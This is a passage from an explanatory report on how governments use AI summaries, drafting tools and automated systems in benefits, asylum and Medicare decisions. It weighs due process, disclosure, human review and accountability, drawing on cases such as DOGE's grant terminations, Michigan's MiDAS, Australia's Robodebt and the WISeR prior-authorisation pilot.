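The termination notices carried the name of Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, but DOGE staff had typed his signature. McDonald didn't know that ChatGPT had written reasons for terminating grants. He asked DOGE to spare projects where the stated reason for termination showed no link to DEI, but conceded that it was "your decision". DOGE refused. In May 2026 McMahon, the federal judge in the case, ruled that the terminations were unlawful. She also permanently barred the government from giving them any effect, according to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

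McMahon based her ruling on free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of any legal authority over the grants. She did not decide the case on procedural due process, and the terminations would probably have been just as unlawful if staff had made up the reasons without AI. But the case shows that an official did not make the decision issued in his name. National associations had to sue and obtain sworn testimony from several officials to establish this, and few people who have lost a benefit could do the same.

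British law imposes a similar duty. Three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, apply it to the Home Office's asylum tools in Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026). A campaign group commissioned their opinion and it doesn't bind courts, but it analyses the tools' legal position in detail. They argue that officials must consider everything relevant themselves, even if an AI tool has already done so. They see no problem if a caseworker reads the whole transcript and uses the summary as an aid. But if a caseworker relies on a summary that leaves out the warrant for Yusuf's arrest, a court could overturn the refusal because the caseworker missed relevant evidence, or because the decision rests on a mistake of fact.

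The barristers understood in February 2026 that caseworkers using the tools were still exercising their own judgement, and they do not accuse the Home Office of handing decisions over to AI. They could find no clear guidance that caseworkers must consider all the original material, but they quote the department's reply that the decision-maker must review the full transcript. Norris told Parliament the same in April. The requirement is therefore on record, so a legal challenge would probably depend on whether caseworkers follow it.

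In a British extradition appeal, the Crown Prosecution Service cited cases that did not exist. It accepted that generative AI was the likely source and blamed a lawyer for not checking the citations. According to *AI Reliance, CPS practice and public law risk*, by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, the court emphasised that "internally generated summaries, however produced" can't replace an authority's independent judgement. The case was about false citations rather than a fact missing from a summary, but the same principle would apply to a caseworker who read only the summary of Yusuf's interview.

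### Must the claimant know about the AI and see its output?

*Goldberg* requires an agency to give claimants notice of its reasons in terms they can understand, but does not require it to name the tools it used. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) recommends that agencies also notify the public before adopting an automated system and tell each person whose case the system helped to decide. The notice should contain enough detail for the person to understand how the agency reached the decision and what they would have to present to contest it.

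The level of detail matters. Ruth could do nothing with "We used software to process your claim," but if she were told "The summary of your file lists no limit on how long you can sit," she would know to point to page 640.

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which concerned the same disability programme, offers a better American argument for showing the claimant the summary. George Eldridge lost his benefits and argued that, as in *Goldberg*, he should have had a hearing first. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because people could already correct the written record before their benefits stopped. The agency told them its provisional conclusion and reasons, summarised the evidence it considered most important, and let them see the file and respond. The Court's reasoning is harder to apply if the examiner relies on a summary that the claimant never sees.

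In Britain, barristers writing for Open Rights Group argue that fairness already entitles asylum seekers to know that AI is being used and how, and to receive the summaries. They think this argument is strongest for the interview summariser, because applicants know better than anyone what they said. They conclude that not telling applicants about the AI is "likely to be unlawful". EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports that Open Rights Group expects the opinion to open the way for legal challenges.

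The Home Office has not accepted this. When asked in April 2026 how applicants learn about the use of AI, Norris replied that the department does not release details of its processes or tools to claimants, and that AI had not changed this. In October, Open Rights Group found that claimants were still not being told about the use of AI. Illingworth points out that claimants can correct the interview record but cannot see the summary of the interview.

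The department could defend this by comparing the summary to a caseworker's private notes, which claimants don't usually see before a decision either. Such notes record what someone who knew the evidence thought was important, so the comparison is reasonable if the caseworker has read the transcript. If the caseworker has read only the AI summary, the summary is in practice the evidence, and Yusuf has had no chance to answer it.

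Disclosure would add little work or delay in most cases. If the Home Office sent Yusuf's lawyer the summary and allowed a week for comments, the lawyer could reply with one sentence about the warrant on page 41. A week is short compared with the months many claimants wait. Claimants who have no lawyer and don't read English would need a translation, and caseworkers would have to deal with some arguments about wording. Landau and colleagues note that a right to contest a decision is of little use if only educated people with money can exercise it.

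Data protection law offers another way to get the summary. The summary is personal data about Yusuf, and probably covers his politics or religion, which the law protects more strictly. Under the UK's version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), he can ask for a copy and have mistakes corrected. He can also ask the department to add missing information, which suits a missing warrant better than the right to correct errors. An exemption covers cases where using these rights would prejudice immigration control, but the barristers can't see how it would apply. In practice, though, Yusuf won't ask for the summary if nobody has told him it exists.

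He also needs the summary that the caseworker saw. Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies be able to reproduce any decision when it is challenged, with the same inputs giving the same outputs. That is difficult with language models, because they often word the same answer differently each time and vendors replace them every few months. Saving each summary with the case file is easier and more reliable. Norris has said that the department logs every question put to the tool that searches country information and can audit the logs, but he did not say whether claimants could see them.

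### What reasons does the agency owe?

Under *Goldberg*, the official must state the reasons for a decision and the evidence behind it, but need not write a full legal opinion. British judges expect more in asylum cases. The barristers cite an earlier ruling in which a court said that officials' reasoning must show they properly considered every factor that might help the applicant.

This gives Yusuf some protection against omissions, even if he never sees the summary. His lawyer can compare the refusal letter with the interview transcript. If the letter doesn't mention the warrant, the omission is a strong ground for appeal, and nobody has to prove what the caseworker read. But this protection helps him only after the refusal, and only if he appeals, which some people don't do.

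The protection also weakens if AI writes the letter. A model with access to the transcript could easily add "I have considered the warrant but give it little weight". If a caseworker merely approved that sentence, the letter would appear to meet the courts' expectation even though nobody had weighed the warrant.

Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn't Make it Up*, a commentary by a supporter of AI in public administration, notes that language models could help officials give clearer and fuller reasons than they would write unaided, but that a lazy decision-maker might let the model make the decision. The commentary responds to an extreme case in Quebec, where a judge annulled an arbitrator's award in April 2026 because it rested on legal authorities that AI had invented, according to *Quebec Court Voids Arbitrator's Award Built on AI-Generated Fake Legal Citations*. The arbitrator was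 not a government official, but a benefits decision that rested on invented authorities would have the same defect.

In August 2026, the Gujarat High Court in India quashed a tax order because the officer had relied on AI-generated judgments. The officer must now consider the taxpayer's reply and issue a new order with reasons, LiveLaw reports. The state also told its tax officers to check any legal authority found by AI against official sources before using it. Supreme Court Observer argues that such checking is part of the duty to give reasons, because AI can produce text that looks like elaborate legal reasoning but has none of its substance.

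The British case of the Moroccan woman may be another example. The judge suggested that AI might have invented the country note behind the decision to refuse her, according to The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited*.

New Zealand's Court of Appeal has ruled in a case about inaccurate criminal history reports from an automated system at the Ministry of Justice. A lawyer quoted in NBR's *Appeal Court ruling a warning to Govt on AI use, lawyer says* reads the ruling as confirming that people can challenge AI-driven government decisions in court.

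None of these rulings involves an AI summary that left out evidence. Omissions may still be common, because a lawyer can't easily find one in a summary the agency doesn't disclose. Unless agencies start disclosing their summaries, the case law is likely to deal mostly with fabrications.

### How much human reading is worth its cost

The *Mathews* decision also set out the test that US courts still use to decide how much procedure is enough. A court weighs three factors:

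1. the importance of what the person could lose
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce it
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

A hypothetical agency decides 100,000 claims a year with AI summaries. If officials rely on the summaries alone, 4% of claims end in a wrongful denial. If they also read the files, which takes 30 minutes per claim, the figure drops to 2.5%. Reading the files would therefore prevent 1,500 wrongful denials a year, or one for about every 33 hours of reading. It would take 50,000 staff hours a year, the work of roughly 28 full-time officials.

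The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| What officials do | Staff hours | Wrongful denials prevented | Hours for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 100,000 files | 50,000 | 1,500 | 33 |
| Read only the 40,000 files in which the AI summary points to a denial | 20,000 | 1,500 | 13 |
| Read all files, but 900 of the 1,500 claimants would have won on appeal anyway | 50,000 | 600 | 83 |
| Read all files, but too quickly, so the rate only falls from 4% to 3.9% | 50,000 | 100 | 500 |

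The second row shows that a court or agency should compare several safeguards, not just full reading and no reading. This row is based on the assumption that all the preventable errors are in those 40,000 files. The third row counts only denials that would never have been corrected. It leaves out the other 900 people, who would have received their money after waiting months.

If an hour of staff time costs $60, each wrongful denial prevented in the first row costs $2,000. For disability benefits worth around $270,000 over a lifetime, reading is clearly worth the cost. For food benefits of $300 a month that a family could reapply for after six months, the loss is $1,800, slightly less than the cost of preventing it. But $1,800 means far more to a family that can't buy food than $2,000 does to a state. The Court didn't say how to weigh a family's money against a state's, so judges have to decide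 for themselves.

The test also doesn't determine who should bear the burden. The same 50,000 hours could instead shorten the queue for everyone. The Court recognised in 1976 that money spent on extra procedure may come at the expense of people who are entitled to benefits. An average can also hide an unfair distribution of errors. If most of the 1,500 errors affected claimants with limited English, a judge might consider human reading of the file essential for them and optional for others.

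Even the basic error rate is open to argument. Eldridge pointed out that claimants who appealed to a hearing won almost 59% of the time. The Court calculated that only 3.3% of all denials were reversed, leaving out those the agency had already corrected on reconsideration. It added that bare statistics rarely give a satisfactory measure of fairness.

### Is untested AI a breach of due process?

The calculation above is possible only because the error rates are invented. A real agency that has never tested its AI can't estimate the second factor. This is the core of Ho and colleagues' argument that adopting AI without evaluating it probably violates due process. Without error rates, nobody can say whether human reading is a vital safeguard or a waste of time, and an agency that goes ahead anyway exposes claimants to a risk it hasn't measured.

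They also think evaluation protects more people than appeals do. An appeal corrects one decision, if the claimant has the energy to bring it, while a test before launch could stop a bad system from making thousands of wrong ones. They take this idea from the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who argued in 1974 that fairness in large benefits programmes depends more on managers' quality control than on individual hearings.

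This is a convincing account of what agencies ought to do, but courts have not adopted it as law. In the federal case over Michigan's unemployment fraud system, most of the claimants dropped out because the judges thought their situations differed too much for a joint lawsuit. The appeals court then ruled that the officials were immune from the claims of the four who remained, because earlier cases had not clearly established that such conduct was illegal. Ho and colleagues complain that the case depended on the wording of notices and had little to do with how the software was designed or supervised.

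In a parallel case in Michigan's own courts, the state Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the claimants could seek damages if they could prove their allegations. The ruling has been described as a finding that untested automation violated the state constitution, but the court did not find the allegations true.

One objection is that this argument holds AI to a higher standard than people. Hardly any benefits office has tested its staff in this way, and a human system can violate due process just as badly. In a 2024 case that didn't involve AI, a federal court ruled against Missouri because its food benefits office had denied people for missing an interview that its overloaded phone lines made almost impossible to get. If the law requires tests only for new technology, agencies may keep a bad old system.

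Ho and colleagues accept that this is a problem. They suggest matching the amount of testing to the stakes, exempting small pilots that have safeguards, and letting agencies measure their staff's accuracy at the same time as the AI's. This is a good answer for a tool that sorts documents, and it also works for summaries, provided the agency starts small. For the invented agency above, a trial with 1,000 claims in each group would be too small. If the rates came out as expected, at 4% and 2.5%, the true benefit of reading could still be anything from nothing to about three percentage points.

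British law may already require something similar. Under the *Tameside* duty, public bodies must take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they act. The barristers' opinion for Open Rights Group argues that the Home Office therefore had to measure how often its tools are inaccurate, whether they make decisions worse, whether they discriminate, and whether a non-AI alternative would save as much time. On this view, it must also keep monitoring the tools after launch. The Home Office can cite its pilot, but caseworkers in the pilot saw only summaries that specialists had already vetted.

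A deeper objection is that due process requires more than accurate decisions. An AI system might send each claimant a one-line result and wrongly deny 1% of them, while officials who listen to each claimant and explain their decisions wrongly deny 3%. The AI makes fewer errors, but someone who loses her income may reasonably feel that the state owes her an explanation and a chance to answer, even if the decision was right. Mashaw made this criticism of *Mathews* in 1976, arguing that the Court's focus on accuracy left out dignity and trust.

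Ho and colleagues agree with him, and say that evaluations should also measure outcomes such as customer satisfaction. But satisfaction is a poor substitute for dignity. Chen and colleagues' findings on minimal human review suggest that an agency could score well on satisfaction by hiring people to sign drafts they haven't read.

Hearings also improve accuracy in a way no evaluation can, by helping the agency find which individual decisions are wrong. A test may show only that 1,000 of the agency's denials are wrong. Yusuf knows about the warrant, and Ruth knows that she never had back surgery, so they can identify their own cases as wrong if somebody shows them what the AI wrote and listens to the reply.

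Still, dignity alone can't justify keeping the less accurate system. The 2,000 extra people whom the officials wrongly deny are unlikely to feel that the state treated them with more respect. Agencies will seldom have to choose between accuracy and dignity, since they can usually use the more accurate system and still give reasons and a human hearing to everyone who contests the result.

### Could a summary count as an automated decision?

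Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for decisions that the person consents to, that are necessary for a contract, or that are authorized by a law with safeguards. An agency can seemingly avoid the article by having an official sign each decision.

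In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a German lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a company that calculates people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would owe people no explanation, and the lender would not know how the score was calculated.

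Asylum seekers may face a similar gap. A caseworker who relies on the summary of Yusuf's interview can't explain why it omits the warrant, and the model's developer has no relationship with Yusuf. The reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that if caseworkers draw strongly on summaries, the summaries should be treated as part of an automated decision.

A neutral interview summary differs from a credit score because it doesn't point to an outcome. The court noted that a poor credit score nearly always led to a refusal, whereas two caseworkers could read the same summary and disagree, so a court would probably not treat the summary as the decision. It might do so if the summary also rated the claimant's credibility. A draft denial like those Nevada's unemployment tool writes would be even closer to a decision, and an estimate that a teenager is 22 would be very similar to a credit score if officials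 nearly always followed it.

*When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) examines how far the GDPR and the EU's newer AI Act can deal with such systems in migration and asylum. If a tool falls under Article 22 of the GDPR, the person affected gains a right to an explanation. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a contract. It held that she must be able to understand which of her data affected the result and how, and that giving her a complicated formula would not be enough.

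British courts may take these rulings into account but don't have to follow them, and the UK has since changed its own version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The Act allows more such decisions than the old rule did, but organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention, and contest the result.

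The test of "meaningful human involvement" is closer to the issue than whether someone signed the decision, but it doesn't settle whether reading a summary is enough. The Home Office could argue that a caseworker who reads a summary, thinks about it and chooses an outcome is obviously involved. Yusuf's lawyer could reply that nobody can make a meaningful decision about evidence they haven't seen. The lawyer's argument matters more in asylum than elsewhere because the Act keeps much tighter limits on solely automated decisions that use data about religion, politics or sexuality. Ministers can also make regulations defining meaningful involvement, so the government that runs the asylum tools could influence the answer.

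## Who answers for a wrong decision?

A judge who finds that the Home Office was wrong to refuse Yusuf asylum can allow his appeal. The judge probably won't say whether the mistake came from the caseworker, the caseworker's manager or the AI summary, because the judge only has to decide whether Yusuf needs protection. Somebody else has to find out what caused the mistake and stop it from happening again.

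### One refusal and the people behind it

Suppose the caseworker read only the summary, which left out the warrant for Yusuf's arrest. At least five people or organisations contributed to the refusal:

| Who | Contribution | What others can make them do |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Signed the refusal without reading the transcript | Explain it to a manager, retrain or face discipline |
| Manager | Set a target that left too little time to read | Explain it to senior officials or inspectors, change the target |
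| Home Office | Put the tool into use and didn't vet this summary | Reconsider the claim, pay legal costs and sometimes compensation |
| AI supplier | Provided the model that omitted the warrant | Whatever its contract with the Home Office requires |
| Minister | Answered for the rollout in Parliament | Explain it, correct wrong statements, perhaps resign |

Each of them can blame someone else. The caseworker had a target to meet, and the manager assumed that staff followed the instruction to read everything. The supplier told the Home Office to check the model's output. The minister relied on officials' advice. The caseworker is the only one who clearly broke a rule, but did not choose the tool or the target. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

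Michele Gilman, a law professor who represents people on benefits, argues that agency officials must ultimately answer for the result, whatever the vendor or the AI did, States Newsroom reports. This makes practical sense because the agency chose the tool, sets the targets and holds the files, so only the agency can find and reopen other cases with the same fault. Disciplining one caseworker doesn't correct those cases. A good contract can require the supplier to hand over its test results or pay for staff to re-read the affected files, but Yusuf usually can't enforce a contract between the supplier and the Home Office.

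Ministers rarely resign over wrong decisions in individual cases. Amber Rudd resigned as Home Secretary in 2018, after her department had wrongly treated long-settled Caribbean migrants as illegal immigrants, but she said she resigned because she had inadvertently misled MPs about targets for removing people. A minister could face similar trouble over statements about AI. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence, and if the department's logs showed that many don't, a minister would have to explain why.

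### Michigan's fraud accusations

In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud. According to an advocacy group cited by States Newsroom, the system flagged any mismatch in the data, however small, as fraud, and claimants had ten days to respond. It also created mismatches by averaging people's income over each quarter. If a worker earned $1,000 a week for six weeks, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter, the system would average her pay to about $460 a week and flag her for hiding that amount in each week she was on benefits.

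The agency demanded roughly five times what it had paid out, so a person who had received $3,000 could owe about $15,000. Claimants could get human review only by appealing to an administrative law judge. Gilman argues that even this review was meaningless because nobody could explain the system's findings.

Accounts of the scandal give different totals because they count different groups of cases. State auditors reviewed only some of the accusations. The unemployment agency's fuller review, finished in 2017, covered its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015, including those in which staff had played some part.

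| Review | Accusations | Share wrong | Wrong accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' partial review | about 22,000 | 93% | about 20,500 |
| Agency's review, software alone | about 40,200 | 85% | about 34,000 |
| Agency's review, some human involvement | about 22,600 | 44% | about 10,000 |

Ho and colleagues apply the 93% rate to nearly 40,000 accusations, but that rate comes from the smaller group. By the agency's figures, about 44,000 of about 63,000 accusations were wrong. Staff involvement may have helped, or staff may have handled different kinds of cases, but nearly half of the accusations they handled were still wrong.

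Redress took most of a decade. Claimants sued in 2015, and that year the state stopped letting the software make fraud findings by itself. By 2017 the state had refunded about $21 million. The state Supreme Court later let the claimants' case go ahead, and the state settled it for $20 million in October 2022, nine years after the system's launch. Taxpayers bore the cost because the officials had immunity.

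### What the Robodebt inquiry established

Officials made a similar mistake in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019. They spread people's annual income evenly over the year and demanded repayment from anyone who couldn't disprove the resulting debt. They unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, reported on the scheme in 2023.

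The commission established facts that no individual appeal would have uncovered. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the plan needed a change in the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet said it didn't. The commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet, had allowed his colleagues to be misled, which he denies. It also found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 while it was still running. But the commission could not punish anyone or award money. It referred some people to other authorities, and victims won compensation through a class action.

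The agencies that ran MiDAS and Robodebt acted against people before anyone had looked properly at their cases, and left it to claimants to prove the system wrong. Both systems relied largely on fixed rules, not language models, but an agency that uses a language model can do the same.

Finding the victims of a language model's errors would be harder, though. An agency can search its database for every debt based on averaged income, but a model might omit a warrant from one summary and a medical report from another, with no single faulty rule to search for. The agency would have to compare each summary with its transcript, perhaps with the help of a better model, and it can do this only if it has kept the summaries.

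### Medicare's payments for denials

Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for the Michigan claimants, told States Newsroom that private companies are now "basically writing regulations" to save money. A new programme in Medicare, the US public health insurance for people who are over 65 or disabled, goes further and pays companies a share of the savings.

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation, which means approval before treatment. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began testing it in six states under the name WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The test covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or misuse, such as spinal injections for back pain.

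Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor can ask for approval first, or treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Either way, a technology company under contract to CMS decides with the help of AI. A clinician has to review a request before the company refuses it. A second company, which processes Medicare claims for the region, then denies any claim the first one has rejected. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision, notes that CMS pays these regional processors the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide.

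The contractors in WISeR earn money only when they deny a treatment. CMS starts with the treatment's average cost and subtracts a percentage for denials that would have happened anyway. The contractor gets 25% of the rest, and a poor quality score cuts this by 5 or 10%. For a $1,000 treatment with a 10% deduction, the contractor earns $225 for a denial, or $202.50 with the worst possible score.

Suppose a contractor makes 10,000 correct refusals at $225 each and adds 800 wrong ones that nobody overturns. If its quality score falls to the middle band, it still earns $58,500 more than it would have without the wrong refusals. If its score falls to the lowest band, it earns $63,000 less. With 1,200 wrong refusals, it earns more even in the lowest band. These figures leave out the cost of the reviews and the risk of losing the contract, which is probably the stronger deterrent.

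CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* defends the design on the grounds that CMS audits the contractors' decisions and can expel a company that makes too many mistakes. Doctors can resubmit requests as often as they like. Contractors bear the cost of reviewing those requests again, and they lose their payment if a later appeal succeeds. CMS also points out that it hasn't changed what Medicare covers, and that unnecessary procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection.

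These are real safeguards, but the one based on appeals has a large gap. A patient can appeal only a denied claim, and a claim exists only after treatment. If a contractor refuses a request in advance, the doctor can appeal only after treating the patient anyway and submitting a claim that Medicare will deny. A patient who can't risk having to pay the bill may go without treatment. There is then no claim to appeal, and the contractor keeps its payment.

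### What the WISeR records show

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for the programme's records in March 2026. According to the first batch, released in September, two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Health insurers' refusal rates ranged from 2% to 25% in 2025, according to an analysis by the research organisation KFF, reported in *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026).

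A high refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that many refusals were wrong. CMS chose services that it believes doctors overuse, and doctors who are new to the paperwork may leave out documents. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre running the test, said he had expected some difference from private Medicare plans at the outset. The public still can't tell how many refusals were wrong. EFF's list of the released records includes the rules for auditing contractors but no audit results or figures on successful appeals.

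Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced a second release of more than 800 pages on 27 October. It contains letters that CMS sent to four of the six contractors between January and March. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, describes them:

- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the required three. It took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes.
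- Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all. It blamed technical problems and a late start.
- Virtix, in Washington state, had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its "denial patterns".
- Innovaccer, in Ohio, had missed an extended deadline to open its website for requests, and CMS threatened to withhold its pay.

CMS does make contractors explain and correct faults, but most of these faults were administrative and had little to do with AI. According to EFF, Innovaccer had told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. Incorrect refusals are harder to notice than administrative faults such as missing letters.

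Delay can harm patients even if the contractor eventually approves the request, and an appeal can't undo the delay. EFF found a request that had waited 83 days. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer who spent ten hours on the road to get one spinal injection because he unexpectedly needed approval.

The programme seems to reduce treatment. In its first six months, the use of spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states, and other targeted services fell by about 20%, according to a study in the medical journal JAMA that Levin-Scherz (2026) summarises in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. This is a success for patients and taxpayers if those treatments were useless, but wrong refusals would produce the same drop.

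Congress could stop the programme but hasn't. GAO concluded in May that CMS should have submitted the notice launching WISeR to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. Democrats were still pressing CMS for more data in June (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the programme, but the bill stalled, according to Hanson.

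### Why appeals catch few mistakes

Medicare's private plans have required prior authorisation for years, so they have better figures on appeals. KFF found that patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the plans' refusals in 2023 and won at least partly in 81.7% of those appeals. For every 1,000 refusals, there were 117 appeals and about 96 full or partial reversals. People who don't appeal probably have weaker cases, but if even a quarter of the other 883 refusals were wrong, about 220 mistakes would have gone uncorrected, more than twice as many as the appeals corrected.

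People who depend on benefits are also badly placed to appeal. Lord points out that they have the least access to legal help, and that some have no computer or can't meet tight deadlines. An agency that judges its AI by the number of successful appeals may therefore think the AI works best for the people least able to appeal.

Yusuf can win his appeal by pointing to the warrant, but he can't blame a summary that nobody has told him about. The judge then corrects one refusal, and the Home Office has no particular reason to check its other summaries. The Home Office could learn more from the appeal if it recorded whether the summary had left out the fact that decided the case.

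Lawsuits can challenge the system behind the decisions, but they are slow and depend on a few determined people. Ho and colleagues argue that benefits agencies can't rely on a handful of plaintiffs to keep them within the law when automated systems make so many decisions so quickly.

### Inspectors, auditors and ombudsmen

An inspector can investigate without waiting for a claimant to complain. WIRED reported in October 2026 that the UK's borders inspector was interested in examining the Home Office's asylum tools. Inspectors could compare the transcript, summary and decision for a sample of claimants, and ask for the summariser's unpublished instructions and relevance scores.

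But the inspector can only make recommendations, and the Home Secretary receives the reports and decides when to publish them. In February 2024 the Home Office published 13 of them on one day, nine days after it dismissed the inspector, David Neal, over disclosures to a newspaper.

In the United States, inspectors general work inside federal departments but also report to Congress. They can find faults that individuals would struggle to spot, such as the omission of favourable findings from the VA's automated decisions and letters. They can't order a department to change its tools, and the president can remove them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17, including those who oversaw veterans' benefits and Medicare. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

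An ombudsman investigates complaints for free and can recommend an apology or compensation. This suits people who can't afford a lawyer, but someone has to notice a problem and complain. In Britain, a complaint about a government department normally has to go through a member of Parliament. Officials can also mislead an ombudsman, as happened in Robodebt. The Information Commissioner has stronger powers over the asylum tools, since he can order an organisation to stop using personal data unlawfully and can fine it.

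All these bodies depend on the agency's records. If the Home Office doesn't keep the summary that Yusuf's caseworker read, an inspector may be able to tell that the refusal was wrong, but not whether the AI contributed to it.

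## What safeguards do governments' own rules demand, and are they followed?

Inspectors and courts usually see an AI tool only after it has harmed someone. Governments also have rules meant to make agencies test AI beforehand and keep a person in charge of it. The American, European, Canadian and British rules include broadly similar safeguards, but they differ on whether those safeguards apply to a tool that only summarises, drafts or flags errors while an official formally makes the decision.

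### Four sets of rules

A 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), requires US federal agencies to apply seven safeguards to "high-impact" AI. They include testing before launch, a written impact assessment that someone outside the project reviews, continued monitoring and a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the tool. The memorandum doesn't bind the states, so it doesn't cover Michigan's checker for food benefits or Nevada's drafting tool for unemployment appeals. It also creates no rights for the public, so Ruth Keller couldn't rely on it to challenge her disability denial.

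The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes legal duties on suppliers of AI systems and on the public bodies that use them. Its "high-risk" category includes systems that evaluate who is eligible for public benefits or help authorities examine asylum claims. The duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them, partly because the technical standards that suppliers need were late. The duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026, only one of the standards had appeared.

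According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line with the Act. An agency could therefore install an AI system for benefits claims in November 2027 and run it for more than two and a half years before it had to comply.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board first issued in 2019, binds most federal departments. A department answers a questionnaire about each system, and the score places the system on one of four levels, with more duties at higher levels.

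Britain relies more on advice. The government's AI Playbook of February 2025 gives civil servants ten principles, one of which is to have "meaningful human control". The firmest British rule is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which requires central departments to describe certain tools in a public register.

| | US memorandum | EU AI Act | Canadian directive | UK playbook and register |
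|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Federal agencies with high-impact AI | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI | Federal departments whose systems make or support decisions about people | Playbook: government generally; register: mainly central departments |
| Testing | Before launch and afterwards | Before launch and afterwards | Before launch and afterwards, with peer review from level II | Advised |
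| Human review | Suitable oversight, plus an appeal where appropriate | Trained staff who can override the system | A person makes the final decision at levels III and IV | Advised |
| Notice to the person | Not required | Required | Required | Advised |
| Publication | Yearly inventory | EU database, with a closed section for asylum tools | Impact assessment | Register entry |
| Waivers or special approval | Agency's chief AI officer can waive safeguards | A regulator can allow exceptions | Treasury Board must approve level IV systems | Exemptions for sensitive information |

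The American memorandum provides for human review of AI-enabled decisions, when appropriate, but doesn't require agencies to tell the people affected that AI was involved. The version the Biden administration issued in 2024 did require notice. Without notice, someone like Ruth may never learn that she can ask for a human review.

### Does a tool that only assists count?

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to government services. Having a person make the decision doesn't automatically exempt the tool. But according to a footnote, AI can be part of the process of making such a decision without being a principal basis for the result.

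By that test, an AI summary of Ruth's file probably isn't a principal basis for the decision if her examiner also reads the file. If the examiner reads only the summary, the decision seems to have no other basis. The same software can therefore be high-impact in one office but not in another, and the agency has to classify it before knowing how staff will use it.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets policy for the federal workforce, concluded that AI used to help evaluate job applicants, or to check files before a job offer, is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). OPM reasoned that an official who "independently reviews supporting data", evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work has supplied the justification for the decision.

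This test is reasonable and stricter than asking who signed the decision. An examiner who reads only the summary of Ruth's file would fail it. But an agency that classifies a tool as low-impact on the assumption that officials will review the evidence no longer has to monitor the tool. If officials later stop reading the evidence, the tool becomes high-impact, but the memorandum does not require the agency to find out.

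A tool that drafts Ruth's denial should be harder to exempt, because it proposes both the result and the reasons. Under OPM's reasoning, it could still be exempt if an official actually works through the evidence before adopting the draft. A tool that flags errors in drafts seems to pose less risk if a flag only prompts someone to look again. The risk is greater if the agency sends out every unflagged draft unread, because the lack of a flag is then enough to release the decision. The memorandum covers this danger in general terms by listing AI that "silently declines to take an action" among the sources of risk.

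Its list of sensitive uses also treats similar tools differently. The list includes AI translation that directly informs an agency's decision but doesn't mention summarising, although a summary of an asylum interview can lose as much as a translation of it. A summariser might still fall under a broader entry, such as deciding benefit claims or preparing risk assessments of asylum seekers. But even a listed use is presumed high-impact only if the AI is a principal basis for the decision, so an agency can't tell from the list alone whether a use is high-impact.

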